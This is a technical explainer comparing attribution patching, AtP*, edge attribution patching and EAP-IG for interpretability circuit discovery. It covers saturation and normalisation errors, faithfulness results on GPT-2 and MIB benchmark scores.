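An attention head compares the current token's query vector with each available token's key vector to get the scores that go into its softmax. Suppose there are two tokens and F is the attention weight on the first. On the clean prompt, the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, so F is 0.998. If swapping the query lowers the score difference to −2, F falls to 0.119. The slope of F with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025 at the clean end, so multiplying that gradient by the change of 8 gives an estimated drop of about 0.02, while the actual drop is about 0.88.

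| Estimated drop in F | Difference falls from 6 to −2 | Difference falls from 6 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, clean end | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One gradient plus a second-order term | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Average over five steps | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Exact drop | 0.88 | 0.995 |

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for attribution patching. The correction uses the curvature at the clean end, which is also small on a plateau, so this example suggests that curvature at one point can't correct for severe saturation. Averaging the gradients at the two ends helps only if at least one end lies off the plateau.

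Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem without averaging. For each swapped query or key, they recompute the softmax exactly, then multiply the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example this gives the exact drop, because F is linear in the weight. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. In the largest model, many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys that greatly changed the attention weights when swapped. The softmax correction fixed most of the low rankings among attention components.

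The remaining errors occurred when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancelled its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is only 0.01. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*. It found the most important components with less total computation than patching components individually or in groups, but none of those alternatives averaged gradients along a path.

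### Normalisation layers

Transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to a head or MLP. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. A small constant prevents division by zero. Without that constant, multiplying the input x by any positive α does not change the layer's output N(x), so N(αx) = N(x).

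Let F be any output computed from N(x) alone. F(αx) doesn't change with α, so its derivative with respect to α is zero. By the chain rule, at α = 1,

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x) = 0

Gradient × input therefore sums to zero, whatever the value of F. For example, if a simplified layer only divides the vector by its length, the output F = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) at (3, 4) is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The gradient × input scores are 0.384 and −0.384, so the two features also tie by absolute size.

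With the constant included under the square root, IG from a zero baseline satisfies completeness again, but the scores depend on the constant's size. A constant of 0.00001 gives scores of about 3.31 and −2.71, and a smaller one would make both larger in magnitude. Patching usually avoids this problem because its baseline is the activation from another prompt.

A related problem remains when the whole vector is swapped. The clean vector's own terms sum to zero, so the one-gradient estimate is proportional to the replacement's length, although the real effect depends only on the replacement's direction. Some researchers therefore treat the divisor as fixed when they compute the gradient. The table shows both estimates for the simplified layer.

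| Replacement for (3, 4) | True change in F | One gradient | One gradient, divisor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| (8, 6) | 0.2 | 0.448 | 1.0 |

Fixing the divisor works when the two vectors have similar lengths, which Kramár and colleagues expect is usually true. They think fixing the divisor would probably help when patching the residual stream, but they left a proper test to later work.

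In a whole transformer, the sum isn't exactly zero because the residual stream also bypasses each normalisation layer. The example still fits Nanda's results on GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was a poor approximation for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, whose outputs are large relative to the stream at that point. It was a good approximation for the other layers' outputs and for individual heads, which change the divisor less.

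However, normalisation may not be the main source of error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small and in a version without layer normalisation, on prompts like the one about John and Mary. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, removing normalisation did not bring the results of the two methods closer together.

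### Finding circuits in GPT-2

A ranking of connections can be more informative than a ranking of heads, because it also shows where each head sends its output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied attribution patching to connections. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each connection by multiplying the difference in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

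"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared the circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) with circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the three, EAP recovered these circuits better than ACDC, which removes connections by repeated activation patching. But EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by activation patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, the two sets of scores had an R² of 0.27.

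The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. This low slope reflects scatter, although Syed and colleagues took it to mean that EAP doubles the real effects. A least-squares slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. EAP did clearly overestimate the effects of a few connections, because the output curve flattened on the way to the corrupted activation.

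Matching a known circuit doesn't guarantee that the chosen connections can do the task. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for the John and Mary task. This circuit recovered none of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. They therefore measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

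They ranked the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 Small for six tasks, using EAP and their averaged version, EAP-IG, with five steps.

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Name who receives an object | Both methods level off at 0.6, and activation patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Choose a pronoun for a profession | Both exceed 0.8, but trail activation patching up to 500 connections |
| Give an end year later than the start year | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 in small circuits |
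| Name a capital's country | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Make a verb agree with its subject | EAP recovers nothing until the circuit has 1,000 connections |
| Name the category of a word | At 2,000 connections, EAP is about halfway to full faithfulness |

On the last task, a version of EAP-IG with a different output measure reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP in GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, although those tests used only 100 examples per task.

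EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, although EAP's ranking of all connections had a higher Kendall correlation with activation patching's. EAP-IG's ranking generally overlapped more with activation patching's only among roughly the top 50 connections. EAP-IG's scores also had a higher Pearson correlation with activation patching's, above 0.8 on every task, and that measure gives large scores more weight. On the verb task, EAP missed one crucial connection, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

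The output measure can make averaging essential. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its original ones. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is also zero and EAP can't rank anything. EAP-IG still works because its path includes mixed inputs where the gradient isn't zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for KL as the attribution measure because researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL too. The log-probability of the correct answer, the output in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), causes a milder form of the problem because its gradient shrinks as the probability of that answer approaches 1.

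### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test in *MIB*, with four tasks, four language models and fixed pairs of prompts. For each ranking, they built circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and measured the area between the circuits' faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness. A score of zero is best, and random rankings score about 0.7.

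In the table, "inputs" and "activations" refer to the two kinds of path. The node methods rank whole components instead of connections. All five replace activations with those from a matched prompt. The averages are unweighted means of the rows above them.

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Node, one gradient | Node, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
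| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
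| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with the input path performs best on average, both on the measure in the table and on a second measure that rewards circuits for raising performance. Its lead over EAP in the table is slight. It scores better in four rows, worse in three and the same in four, and EAP would have the better average without the Qwen indirect-object row. For whole components, averaging helps in ten of the eleven rows. This fits Nanda's observation that larger swaps are harder to approximate with a straight line.

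The measure gives little weight to small circuits because it spreads its weight evenly over the share of connections kept. A ranking could fail completely when up to 5% of the connections are kept, work perfectly from 10% onward, and still score about 0.07. Hanna and colleagues found most of their differences in circuits with no more than about 3% of the connections, so the near tie here doesn't contradict their results.

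The choice of baseline mattered more than averaging the gradients. When EAP used average activations instead of those from the matched prompt, its mean score over the eleven rows worsened from 0.075 to 0.19. However, the test also swaps in activations from the matched prompt, which favours methods that do the same.

Exact activation patching of each connection scored 0.02 on the GPT-2 row, but 0.49 and 0.36 on the two Qwen rows, far worse than either gradient method. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of this. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. More accurate individual scores therefore won't necessarily produce a better circuit. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) gives the same caution about its own method, which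 uses measured errors to improve estimates for single components.

### Results since the benchmark

Later entries to the benchmark improved through methods other than longer averaging. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several rankings worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. *Matryoshka attribution*, which learns its scores through training, reports results 45.9% to 343.0% above the runner-up's, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures come from the method's developers, who retuned gradient × input and IG for the comparison instead of reusing the published scores.

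Ranking components by a single gradient can still fail badly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied models ranging from a two-layer transformer to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, found that attribution patching was negatively correlated with measured patch effects once training had converged, and used IG on the components instead. This could happen if the components with the largest effects were also the most saturated, but the result might have other causes.

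### What the extra gradients cost

Averaging gradients takes fewer steps here than for input features. Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks and found circuits about equally faithful with any number above two. They chose five, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. They suggest that few steps are enough either because clean and corrupted prompts lie closer together than a photograph and a black image, or because finding a good circuit doesn't require accurate scores.

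Intermediate points may be unnecessary, since averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as five-step EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, all but the verb task. The activation path takes much more computation, because five steps per layer in a 32-layer model require 160 forward and backward passes. On the benchmark, the activation path did better than the input path on some rows but much worse on the science questions with Llama.

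One gradient was enough in several settings. EAP equalled or beat the input-path version of EAP-IG on seven of the benchmark's eleven rows. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for ranking neurons over many prompts, where cancellation matters less because it tends to vary by prompt. For attention components, they would add the softmax correction. They are less confident about gradients for whole layers, but a model has few enough layers that researchers can often patch each one directly.
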